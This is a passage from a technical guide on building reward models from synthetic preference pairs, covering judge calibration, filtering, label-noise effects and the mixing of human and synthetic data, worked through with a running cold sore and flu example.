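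Averaging over several explanations has produced small gains or losses in experiments with real judges. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from sampling five explanations and averaging the resulting probabilities. Lee and colleagues got 78.0% agreement on summaries with a single explanation, written by always taking the most probable next token. When they averaged over 16 sampled explanations, agreement fell to between 72.8% and 76.2%, and it fell further when the sampling was more random. They suspect that random sampling produced worse explanations, in which case averaging could not make up for the loss.

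### What written reasons add

A label shows which answer won, but a written reason can also identify the part of the answer that decided it. For the cold sore pair, "the first answer is better because a virus causes cold sores" rules out length and the advice to see a doctor as explanations for the label. "The first answer is better because it is more thorough" supports the same label but teaches the reward model the shortcut of rewarding thoroughness.

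Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, added such reasons to the reward model's input. A language model wrote a short critique of each answer without comparing it to the other. The researchers attached each critique to its answer and trained a scalar reward model on 5,000 human-labelled pairs in this form. With critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, the reward model scored higher on RewardBench than one trained on 200,000 plain pairs, so they estimated that one good critique is worth about 40 plain pairs. With critiques by Command R+, a weaker model, 5,000 pairs were worth about 90,000 plain pairs, or 18 each.

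These ratios depend on which model writes the critiques and how the reward model was trained beforehand. Critiques by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model made a small reward model worse, lowering its accuracy on safety pairs from 60% to 39%. A reward model built on Command R, which had already been trained on preferences, mostly did better without critiques. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised its accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat pairs from 74% to 82% but lowered it in the other three categories. The advantage of Command R+ critiques also shrank as the number of pairs grew and was mostly gone by 200,000 pairs.

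The same critic must also write critiques when the reward model is in use, so best-of-16 would need 16 critiques for every prompt. Some of the measured gain must come from GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of the test answers. Ye and colleagues argue that the method does more than pass on the critic's knowledge, because their reward models beat Command R+ scoring the answers directly. But Command R+ got under 7% of the reasoning pairs right in that test, far below chance, probably because tied scores counted as errors.

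*GFRIEND* uses written reasons to get more training signal from a small preference set. It starts with 3,000 labelled pairs and, with the label hidden, samples several reasoned judgments of each pair, varying the prompt and the sampling randomness. Each judgment whose verdict matches the label is then preferred over each one whose verdict doesn't, so if two of five judgments match, they produce six training pairs. DPO on these pairs of judgments trains a generative reward model.

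Pairs also differ in weight. *GFRIEND* computes each judgment's perplexity, which is low when the model finds its own text predictable, and treats this as confidence. A correct judgment gets a grade g⁺ of 2 if confident and 1 if not, and a wrong one a grade g⁻ of −2 or −1. The weight is

w = ln(1 + exp(α · |g⁺ − g⁻|))

With α = 1, a pair made up of a confident right judgment and a confident wrong one has a weight of 4.0, while a hesitant pair has a weight of 2.1. Training therefore concentrates on questions where the model can generate fluent arguments for either side. If the sampled judgments are all right or all wrong, the original pair contributes nothing.

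With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *GFRIEND* reached 83% on a set of medical preferences, compared with 51% before training and 81% for GPT-4o. On RewardBench it reached 80%. The comparison with scalar reward models is much weaker, because the scalar baseline scored only 47% and 44% on two of the other tests. Those scores are worse than chance even after training on 3,000 pairs, so something was probably wrong with the baseline's training. *GFRIEND* also needs a trustworthy label for every original pair, since a wrong label causes every sound judgment of that pair to be rejected.

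Matching the label is a weak test of a reason. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can be right half the time by guessing, and training then rewards whatever reason it happened to give. In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues address this with human-written critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. The other 48,000 have only labels. A second model learns from the human critiques to list the points that a sound judgment of a given pair should cover. A checker then marks each point as covered correctly, missing or misstated. The quality of the reasons is

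F = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of points in those three groups. With three points right, one missing and one misstated, F is 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong verdict earns a reward of 0, and a right one earns 1 + λF, where λ sets how much the reasons count. A judge that chose the right cold sore answer only because it mentions a doctor would earn 1, and one that identified the virus would earn more.

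When every sampled judgment of a pair is wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing. *EnGRICH* then has the model revise one of them using the list of points and the checker's marks, without giving it the correct verdict. If the revision reaches the correct verdict, *EnGRICH* adds it to the training data.

Across seven benchmarks, this raised the 12-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 63.1% to 70.3%, compared with 67.4% for reinforcement learning on the labels alone. Removing the reward for good reasons increased the share of correct verdicts that rested on unreliable reasons from 17% to 26%, as judged by GPT-5.5 against human critiques. Results improved steadily as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. A team with 120 seeds would have far fewer than 3,000 critiques, though writing a sentence of explanation for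 each seed would take little extra work.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether discarding reasons that lead to the wrong verdict improves training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 9,000 reasoned judgments whose verdicts all matched the labels, and another on 9,000 unfiltered ones. The first scored 70.1% and the second 69.8%, though elsewhere in the paper they write that unfiltered data did better. The noise was mild, since 87–90% of the verdicts were correct before filtering. The filter also checked only verdicts, so the filtered set could still contain bad reasons.

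The result may not carry over to scalar reward models trained on bare labels. A judgment with the wrong verdict can still contain several sensible observations about the two answers, and the model learns from all of that text. In an ordinary preference pair, the label alone determines which way training moves the reward model's scores, so a wrong label moves them in the wrong direction.

### Calibrating the judge in the illustration

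The team chooses a judge made by a different developer than the generator, because judges tend to favour text from related models. The team gives the judge the written rule about false, true and partly true premises, asks for a short explanation, and averages the results over both orders of each pair. On the 60 calibration pairs, the judge agrees with the hand-written label 54 times, or 90%.

The 95% interval for that figure runs from about 80% to 95%. If the rate carried over to the 4,800 candidate pairs, the judge would get about 480 of them wrong, though anything from 240 to 960 is plausible. The uncertainty is greater for any one kind of prompt. For example, only 12 of the calibration pairs have borderline premises, and even if the judge got all 12 right, its true rate on such pairs could still be 76%.

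The interval accounts for sampling error, but it is only valid if the calibration pairs resemble the synthetic ones. Hand-written pairs are usually clearer because the writer deliberately put a particular mistake in one answer and kept it out of the other. In a synthetic pair, the prompt may have lost its false premise, both answers may correct the premise, or both may be wrong. The source of the pairs can matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues' best model picked the better answer in 86% of RewardBench's curated chat pairs but agreed with only 66% of the human votes in PPE.

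Suppose the judge is right on 95% of clear pairs and 70% of unclear ones. If 80% of the calibration pairs are clear, its accuracy on the calibration set is 90%. If only half the synthetic pairs are clear, its accuracy on the synthetic set is 82.5%, and the expected number of wrong verdicts rises from 480 to 840.

Length could also inflate the calibration score. In the flu pair, the better answer has 38 words and the worse one has 15, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would get it right. The edited cold sore pair avoids this problem because both answers are the same length.

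## Checking and filtering the generated pairs

The team in the illustration has 4,800 candidate pairs and a judge that labels 90% of hand-written pairs correctly. The judge will probably do worse on generated pairs, so it should not be the only check. It should run after checks that use less compute, since those can remove some of the bad pairs first.

### From cheap checks to expensive ones

The simplest checks need only a short script. *Skywork-Reward-V2* first removed pairs with a missing answer, then exact duplicates, meaning the same conversation with the same two answers. Generated pairs need a few more rules. A generator asked for a bad answer may open with "Here is a less helpful response", and a reward model could learn the label from that phrase alone. A script can search for such phrases, for answers that stop mid-sentence and for pairs whose two answers are identical, but it can't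 check whether an answer's factual claims are true.

The next check is for copies of test items. The Skywork researchers removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt from a public benchmark. About 23% of the flagged pairs were false alarms. The researchers later searched both prompts and answers for runs as short as five words, using a language model to set aside common phrases, and found no further copies. Like the word-overlap filter for prompts, this search misses reworded copies. The team can run it against public benchmarks, but not against its own sealed test set.

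The next check is whether a pair is relevant to the written rule, which usually requires a language model. In many of the public pairs that the Skywork researchers collected, the user asked something vague and both answers asked for clarification in different words. The researchers had language models tag pairs with the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed and how to judge it. People checked 500 sets of tags and found that the task type was right 96% of the time and the objectivity tag 87% of the time. In the illustration, the useful tag would be the kind of premise, which the team has already checked for every prompt. A pair with a suitable prompt passes this check even if its two answers are equally good.

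A language model can check for the intended difference by reading each answer separately. For a false premise, it judges whether each answer corrects the premise, and the pair passes only if the chosen answer does and the rejected one doesn't. This catches pairs in which both answers make the correction or neither does. If the model had to pick the better answer instead, about half of these pairs would pass by chance. For edited pairs, a word-by-word comparison also helps. The two versions of the cold sore answer differ by five words, and a difference of 40 would mean that the generator had rewritten the answer instead of editing it. The auditor that Zangooei and colleagues used would miss such a rewrite.

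An answer can correct a false premise and still be wrong. For example, "Antifungal creams won't help, because a bacterium causes cold sores" passes all the earlier checks, but the cause is a virus. A person or model has to check whether the label is right, and this is the hardest check to automate. The usual method is to show a judge both answers in random order without the label, and to keep the pair if the judge prefers the answer labeled as chosen.

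A model trained to filter examples can do better than a general model prompted as a judge. *FALCON* compares four filters on 181 hand-checked examples, each a question paired with a database query that should answer it. The query did not fit the question in 28 of them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, prompted as a judge, kept 95% of the good examples but caught only 8 of the 28 bad ones. A much smaller model, trained on about 9,000 examples, half of them deliberately corrupted, kept 93% of the good ones and caught 20 of the bad ones. The other two filters kept an example only if a language model could reproduce its query from the question within three attempts. They caught nearly all the bad examples but discarded more than 90% of the good ones. The researchers chose each filter's threshold on the same 181 examples, so the results look somewhat better than they would on new examples.

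A person reading pairs by hand costs the most, so that check comes last and covers only a sample.

### One judge or two

In the illustration, the generator replaces any pair that fails the earlier checks, so 4,800 pairs still reach the judge. Suppose that 3,600 of them (75%) are correct, and that the judge keeps 90% of the correct pairs and 30% of the 1,200 wrong ones. That leaves 3,240 correct pairs and 360 wrong ones, so 90% of the remaining 3,600 are correct. The judge also discards 360 correct pairs.

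Correct pairs start out outnumbering wrong ones by 3 to 1. The judge is three times as likely to keep a correct pair as a wrong one, so the odds triple to 9 to 1, meaning that 90% of the kept pairs are correct. A second judge with the same rates and independent mistakes would triple the odds again to 27 to 1, or 96%. But if the second judge tends to make the same mistakes as the first, it will also keep most of the wrong pairs that the first one kept. If it keeps 90% of the correct pairs and 90% of the wrong ones that reach it, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

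| Pairs left after | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3,600 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 75% |
| First judge | 3,240 | 360 | 3,600 | 90% |
| First judge, then an independent one | 2,916 | 108 | 3,024 | 96% |
| First judge, then one with the same blind spots | 2,916 | 324 | 3,240 | 90% |

In the last case, the team would pay for a second judge and lose 360 pairs without improving the labels at all.

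*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) describes a similar real case, although its pairs were meant for testing automatic evaluators of customer-service agents, not for training reward models. A language model wrote instructions that steered the agent to do badly, acceptably or well on a criterion such as friendliness, and the transcript with the higher target was treated as the better one. Two judges then checked each pair in turn. Six people, in two panels of three, labelled 150 of the pairs, and each panel's majority vote served as the right answer.

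Before filtering, 73.3% of the labels were right. The first judge raised this to 84.2% by keeping 96 of 110 correctly labelled pairs (87%) and 18 of 40 wrongly labelled ones (45%). The second judge, applied to the remaining pairs, raised it to 84.6%. It kept 88 of 96 correctly labelled pairs (92%) and 16 of 18 wrongly labelled ones (89%), so eight of the ten pairs it removed had the right label.

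The sample is small, and the 95% interval for label accuracy runs from 76% to 90% after either judge. In one panel's half of the sample, the second judge raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.2%, and in the other half it lowered it from 82.5% to 81.1%. Some of the "wrong" labels may also be matters of taste, since two annotators agreed on only 68% of pairs on average. A second judge may well be more useful than it was here. This one, gpt-oss-120b, had also written the steering instructions, so it may have applied the same standard of what a friendly or clear agent sounds like.

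The gains also varied by criterion. For clarity of communication, filtering raised label accuracy from 62% to 81% but kept only 52% of the pairs. For friendliness, it raised accuracy from 90% to 93% and kept 84%. When the judges rejected a pair, Chang and colleagues had the agent retry the task up to twice. These retries produced 230 of the final 1,000 pairs, but the human check covered only first attempts. Labels from retries are probably less accurate, because the tasks that need them are harder and repeated attempts give a bad pair more chances to pass the judges.

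Other evidence suggests that independent judges are hard to find. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Answers counted as right if they matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.39. Applying the design effect used earlier for families of prompts gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. People disagreed about many of these questions, which may make the judges look worse than they are, but Kohli also found only two effective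 votes on preference pairs from RewardBench.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge tends to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself, and that models often share mistakes, especially models from the same developer. Switching to a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised decision model, and that passing items from one judge to another gained little.

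The team can't yet tell whether a second judge would be independent of the first or miss the same problems. The team keeps the 3,600 pairs from the first judge and plans to use its remaining effort to read a sample by hand.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: using people to guide the judges

A judge may become more accurate if it sees how people labelled similar pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* has the most detailed evidence on this, though from a much larger project than the illustration. The project mostly curated existing pairs instead of generating new ones. It gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of them had prompts or answers written by language models. It also started with a public set of 80,000 preference pairs, so it never faced the shortage that a team with 300 does.

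The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered fewer than a million pairs. Each round combined four steps:

1. People check the labels of some pairs, which become the gold set. They must use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run any code. They may consult language models about the rest, but must decide for themselves.
2. The researchers train a reward model on the silver set, which consists of pairs labelled by judges, and keep the version that does best on the gold set.
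3. They find the gold pairs that this reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieve similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
4. Several language models judge the retrieved pairs. Each sees up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. The researchers combine repeated votes from each model, then combine the models, and add the results to the silver set.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 3 depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred:

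k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 · (1 − p), rounded up

A gold pair with p = 0.4 adds eight similar pairs, one with p = 0.7 adds three, and one with p = 0.95 adds only one. Most new labels therefore go to the kinds of pair that the reward model handles badly.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. It used the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. A pair stayed if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the first-stage model or the judges. The judges only had to read pairs whose labels disagreed with the first-stage model. About 5 million pairs passed without a judge reading them. Together, the two stages kept 26 million pairs.

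People then checked random samples of these decisions. They agreed with the labels on 86% of the pairs the filter kept and with 92% of the label reversals it recommended. With two older public reward models in place of the Skywork ones, agreement fell to 71% and 60%, so a consistency filter's accuracy depends on the models it uses.

The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the whole process with parts left out, but they tested the main parts during the first round. The table shows how much each part changed the reward model's average benchmark score. The last three rows come from a separate experiment that compared working methods for the human annotators.

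| What was added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Curation by judges alone | +0.1 |
| Curation by people | +2.3 |
| Similar human-labelled pairs for the judges to consult | +0.9 |
| People who see only the conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| People who also see the tags from language models | +1.1 |
| People who also follow the full protocol, with search and other tools | +3.2 |

In the second experiment, the annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each of the three conditions. Reward models trained on these sets before the annotators labelled them had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided people may only reflect differences between the sets. The full protocol's advantage is too large to explain that way. A quick search would show that the advice about flu is wrong, for example.

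Judges working alone look slightly better in a longer comparison over all eight rounds. The final score was 72.2 with uncurated data, 74.2 with judges and a reward model but no human guidance, and 79.0 with human guidance. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back raised the score with human guidance to 83.0, but barely changed the score without it. Most of the judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers say they could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models at scale. Today's judges might close some of the gap.

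More data did not make up for bad labels. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set did not improve the reward model. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The researchers also measured how often different labellers matched the gold labels. Judges alone matched 75% of the labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. With human guidance and similar gold pairs to consult, the judges matched 93% and 84%. People without language-model tools matched 81% and 76%, but the comparison is slightly unfair to this group because the people who set the gold labels had used such tools.

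All this took fewer than 20 annotators about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week and $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, for a total of roughly 100,000 pairs. The team in the illustration can't do this, but it can borrow the cheapest part by showing its judge the hand-written seeds most similar to each candidate pair. The 60 calibration pairs should not serve as examples, because the team needs them to measure the judge.

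### Keeping easy pairs or hard ones

The second Skywork stage keeps pairs that a reward model agrees with. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) supports this kind of filter, because it found that an independent reward model disagreed with a noticeable share of the labels in open preference datasets, across most types of task. Dropping those pairs removes errors, but it also removes correct pairs that the reward model gets wrong, which are the most useful for training it.

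If the reward model favours long answers, its scores will match the label on the original cold sore pair, in which the correct answer is 53 words longer. They will not match the label on a pair in which "No antifungal will help. A virus causes cold sores" is preferred to a long paragraph about clotrimazole. The filter would then keep the pair that reinforces the bias towards length and drop the one that corrects it.

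Some researchers instead keep the harder pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ranks pairs by the gap between the implicit rewards a trained policy gives the two answers, and keeps those with the smallest gaps. Srivastava and colleagues also kept the harder pairs when they built Crome. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient with respect to the reward gap is about 20 times as large for a pair that the reward model ranks against its label by a gap of 3 as for one it ranks correctly by the same gap. Such a pair is therefore very useful if its label is right, but very harmful if the label is wrong.

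Experiments with DPO mostly favour easier pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) splits UltraFeedback into three groups by how far apart a language model had rated the two answers, then trains on 5,000 pairs from each. The resulting policy was best for the group with the widest gaps and worst for the one with the narrowest. The researchers still advise against discarding the hard pairs, and instead train on the easier ones first.

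In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) discarded the hardest pairs. They trained models on half of the data and measured the loss on the other half, repeating this until every pair had three scores from models that had not trained on it. They then kept only the pairs with the lowest average loss. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, by 9–16% compared with ordinary DPO. After this filtering, training on the easy pairs first made little difference. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs, so the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

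Wrong labels could still explain a good part of the harm done by hard pairs, although Gao, Li and colleagues conclude that most of these pairs are too difficult for the model, not mislabelled. Their main evidence is that reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. But reversing them would not help even if, say, 30% of those labels were wrong, because the other 70% would then be wrong. The researchers also ran this test on the cleaner of their two datasets, while hard pairs did more damage in the other one, which is known to contain wrong labels.

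Filtering out too many pairs can also hurt performance. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that performance fell sharply when the researchers kept only the 10% of pairs with the widest score gaps. They think this suggests that some harder pairs are useful, though the loss of 90% of the data could also have contributed to the drop.

All three of these experiments trained policies, and a scalar reward model might respond differently. But the conflict largely goes away if difficulty is used to choose which pairs to check instead of which to keep. The first Skywork stage looks for pairs like those the reward model gets wrong and relabels them more carefully. After a first round of training, the team in the illustration could similarly have a person read the pairs where the reward model's ranking differs from the label, and keep the correct ones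 however hard they are.

### Auditing a sample by hand

The figure of 90% correct rests on assumed rates for the judge, and the team can only find out the real share by reading some of the 3,600 pairs. It draws 200 at random. The reader sees each prompt with its two answers in random order and without the label, looks up any facts in doubt, and picks the better answer according to the written rule. Suppose that the reader agrees with the label on 180 of them. The 95% margin of error is

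1.96 · √(0.9 · 0.1 / 200) = 0.042

or about 4 points, so the true share is probably between 86% and 94%. In the full set, that means somewhere between 210 and 510 wrong pairs. Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs, or 800. At two minutes a pair, 200 take less than seven hours and 800 take almost 27. The size of the dataset hardly matters, and a random 200 from the 26 million Skywork pairs would give the same margin.

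The margin of error is much wider for any one kind of pair than for the whole sample. About 40 of the 200 pairs will have borderline premises, and if 36 of those are correct, the margin is 9 points. If the team is most worried about borderline cases, it should sample more of them and report them separately.

It also helps to read some of the pairs that the judge rejected. In the illustration, 360 of the 1,200 rejected pairs are correct, and a similar proportion of the first judge's rejections in *PADMÉ* were mistakes (14 of 36). If the good pairs that the judge rejects mostly have borderline premises, the reward model will see too few such pairs, and an audit of the kept pairs may not reveal this because their labels are correct.

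Reversing the labels of rejected pairs worked well for the Skywork researchers, but it would not in the illustration. If every wrong pair has its two answers the wrong way round, reversing all 1,200 rejected pairs would give 840 correct pairs and 360 wrong ones. Adding them to the other 3,600 would lower the share of correct pairs from 90% to 85%.

A single reader also makes mistakes. In *PADMÉ*, all three people on a panel agreed on only 51% of pairs. The team's rule is more specific than "friendliness", so its readers should agree more often, but it is worth having a second person read 50 of the 200 pairs to check. If the two readers often disagree, the rule is probably too vague, and reading more pairs won't fix that.

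The team can also use the 20 wrong pairs found in the audit, all of which the first judge accepted, to test a possible second judge. A second judge with the same error rates but independent errors would accept about six of them, while one with the same blind spots would accept about 18. Twenty pairs are too few to measure a judge's accuracy well, but enough to tell those two cases apart.

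## Mixing synthetic and human examples in training

The team in the illustration now has 3,600 synthetic pairs, 200 of which a person has labelled. With the 120 seeds, that makes 320 pairs with human labels and 3,400 with synthetic ones. About 340 of the synthetic labels are probably wrong. The team can train on both sources together or on one after the other, and it can give some pairs more weight than others. The right choice depends on how wrong labels affect a reward model, which depends a lot on which pairs are mislabelled.

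### Random errors shrink the score gaps

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and every label has the same chance e of being the wrong way round. A label favours A if people preferred A and the label is right, or if they preferred B and the label is wrong. The observed preference rate for A is therefore

(1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) · p

With p = 0.95 and e = 0.10, the observed rate is 0.86. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model's probability equals this rate, which happens at a score gap of ln[rate/(1 − rate)]. The gap is ln(0.86/0.14), or 1.82, with the noisy labels, compared with ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, with clean ones.

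As long as e is below one half, the answers keep their order, because the observed rate is above 0.5 whenever p is. The reward gap shrinks less for close pairs than for clear ones. With e = 0.1, the gap at p = 0.6 falls only from 0.41 to 0.32, while no gap can exceed ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, however sure people are. Best-of-N uses only the order, so it would pick the same answers. In reinforcement learning, smaller gaps make the penalty on drift relatively stronger, so the team may have to lower β.

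All this assumes unlimited data. With limited data, noise also makes the scores less precise. For two evenly matched answers, a pair with noise rate e carries (1 − 2e)² times as much information as a clean one, which is 64% at 10% noise and 16% at 30%.

Experiments mostly agree with the formula. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), accuracy held up until 30–40% of the labels were reversed, while the reward models' probabilities moved towards 0.5. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%.

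To study effects of label errors that accuracy misses, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, although about 11% of preferences flipped. The average score gap halved with 16% of labels reversed for the small model and 33% for the larger one. By the formula, it should halve between 15% (for pairs with p = 0.95) and 25% (for evenly matched pairs), so the larger model's gap shrank less than expected. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust.

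Wu also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling and judged the chosen answers with a reward model trained on clean labels. At 50% noise, the answer that the noisy model scored highest out of 64 was no better than one picked at random. The noisy model's own scores still rose with N, so to a team tracking only those scores, the answers would have appeared to improve steadily.

### Errors that follow length

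Now suppose that the judge never errs when the longer answer is better, but gets 20% of pairs wrong when the shorter one is. If each case makes up half the data, label noise is again 10%. When people prefer the longer answer with probability p, the observed rate for it is

p + 0.2 · (1 − p)

When two answers are equally good, the observed rate of preference for the longer one is 0.6, so the reward model learns to score it 0.41 higher. If people prefer the shorter answer 60% of the time, the probability p that they prefer the longer one is 0.4, and the observed rate is 0.52. The reward model still ranks the longer answer first, and more data of the same kind would reinforce this error.

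Random noise can also make a reward model more dependent on length. In Wu's experiments, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about length or anything else, so the increase presumably came from a tendency the model already had. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) similarly found that, outside language models, label noise and distracting features together made a learned reward much worse.

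The effect of label noise also depends on how close the mislabeled pairs are in score. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps, the reward models learned almost nothing useful, whereas reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left most of the signal intact. A judge is most likely to err on close pairs, so 10% noise from a judge is probably worse than 10% random noise. In the illustration, many of the judge's errors will be on borderline premises.

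### Soft labels and corrected losses

One way to handle noisy labels is label smoothing, which replaces every label of 1 with about 0.9. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that this helps reward models learn from noisy data. It also reports gains from reversing the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength.

Smoothing doesn't undo the shrinkage, though, because on average it changes the target just as more random noise would. In the first example, smoothing to 0.9 moves the observed rate from 0.86 to 0.79 and the gap from 1.82 to 1.31. Smoothing helps because it reduces the pressure on the model to fit each label, including the wrong ones. Soft labels that vary from pair to pair, like those that Lee and colleagues took from the judge's probabilities, can help more if those probabilities are closer to 0.5 when the judge is wrong.

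If the team knows e, it can put the noise into the loss instead:

loss = −ln[e + (1 − 2e) · sigmoid(g)]

where g is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The reward model now has to match the observed rate after the noise, so the best gap goes back to 2.94. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) also corrects for random reversals, in DPO. Its theory assumes a known noise rate, which in practice has to be tuned by cross-validation.

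This loss also gives less weight to pairs that the model ranks firmly against their label. At a score gap of 3 against the label, the gradient shrinks from 0.95 to 0.26 when e is 0.10. This is useful if the label is wrong, but if the model ranks a correct short answer below a long wrong one, the corrected loss reduces the influence of a pair that could correct the model's mistake. Corrections of this kind also don't help with label errors that depend on response length, because they assume the same e for every pair.

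### What a fixed budget buys

Synthetic pairs are so much cheaper than human ones that comparing equal numbers can mislead. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared equal spending instead. They estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, based on crowdworker costs from an earlier project. Their synthetic pairs cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries, so $100 bought 76 human pairs or almost 10,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

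Nearly all the money spent on synthetic examples went to labelling. For helpfulness, the judge accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent, because it was run 32 times on every pair. On average, 92% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority, so using far fewer votes would probably have given nearly the same labels.

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. A judge compared their answers with reference answers. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending for helpfulness and the first $100 for summaries. After that, the win rate levelled off or fell. Olmo 3's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. This fits with *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where millions of extra uncurated pairs brought no improvement.

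Human data behaved very differently. On helpfulness, it barely moved the models at budgets up to $1,000 and became competitive only at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs. Even then it beat the best synthetic result for just two of the three models. On summaries it never caught up. Small amounts could even do harm, as they did for Qwen 2.5 on summaries:

| Human pairs | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
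| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues mixed human and synthetic pairs, spending 95–99% of a $13,000 budget on the human pairs. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama 3.1 on summaries, the mixtures won 52–56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data and 72% for synthetic data.

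This is less discouraging for the illustration than it sounds. Banerjee and colleagues divided the mixture by cost, not by number of pairs, so even the 95/5 split for helpfulness contained about 64,000 synthetic pairs and 9,500 human ones. They don't report weighting the sources or training on them in turn, and they leave small, targeted sets of human data to future work. They trained policies, so the results provide little direct evidence about reward models. A single 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic answers, and a stronger one might have raised the limit on performance.

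The test may have favoured the synthetic data too. The synthetic helpfulness conversations were modelled on the dataset that supplied the test prompts, including the length of its conversations. This can't fully explain the result, because human pairs from that same dataset also did worse than synthetic ones. The weakest human source, Reddit comments ranked by votes, left every model with a lower win rate than it had before training. Comments get votes for being funny or visible early as well as for being helpful, so human data needs checking too.

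The $1.30 price covers crowdwork. The hand-written pairs in the illustration would cost many times more, because someone also has to write two answers and check the facts.

### One pool or two stages

If the team pooled all the pairs with equal weight, its 320 human-labelled pairs would be 8.6% of the data. It could give them more weight, but each increase makes training depend on fewer examples. A standard formula from survey statistics, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives a rough estimate of the effective number of pairs.

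| Total weight on human pairs | Weight of a human pair relative to a synthetic one | Wrong labels, by weight | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% (plain pool) | 1 | 9.1% | 3,720 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 7.5% | 2,770 |
| 50% | 10.6 | 5.0% | 1,170 |

The table treats all human labels as correct and ignores the similarity between prompts from the same seed. Giving the two sources equal weight roughly halves the noise but reduces the effective sample size by more than two thirds.

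There is little evidence on how much weight to give synthetic examples relative to human ones. Shen and colleagues, who chose the preference label before generating the second answer, aimed for equal numbers of human and synthetic pairs. After filtering, 30–50% of their data was synthetic. In a pilot on question answering, using seven synthetic pairs for every human one made the reward model worse. Training on synthetic pairs alone was also generally worse than training on human pairs alone, though the human pairs more closely resembled the human-rated test. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), which trains a language model as a judge, combined the two sources at several weights. Performance was strong at every weight, and mixing gave slight overall gains. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds an equal amount of general preference data to pairs that target a shortcut, so that the reward model doesn't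 lose its general ability.

Many developers instead train in two stages, with the most trusted data last. The first stage is meant to teach the model to compare answers, and the last to settle which answers it rates as better. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes training on public preference sets and then on human annotations. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) describes training a music reward model on model-labelled pairs with label smoothing, and then on 6,647 human-annotated examples.

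Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models first on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, ordered by users' votes, and then on preference sets of three sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a second set of only 7,000 pairs, the first stage raised accuracy on a test of well-written but wrong answers from 78.9% to 86.6%. With 800,000 pairs in the second set, it raised accuracy from 83.4% to 85.7%. A team with little human data therefore stands to gain the most from a first stage. This result may not carry over to synthetic pairs, however, because StackExchange votes come from people and may have fewer shared quirks than one generator's output.

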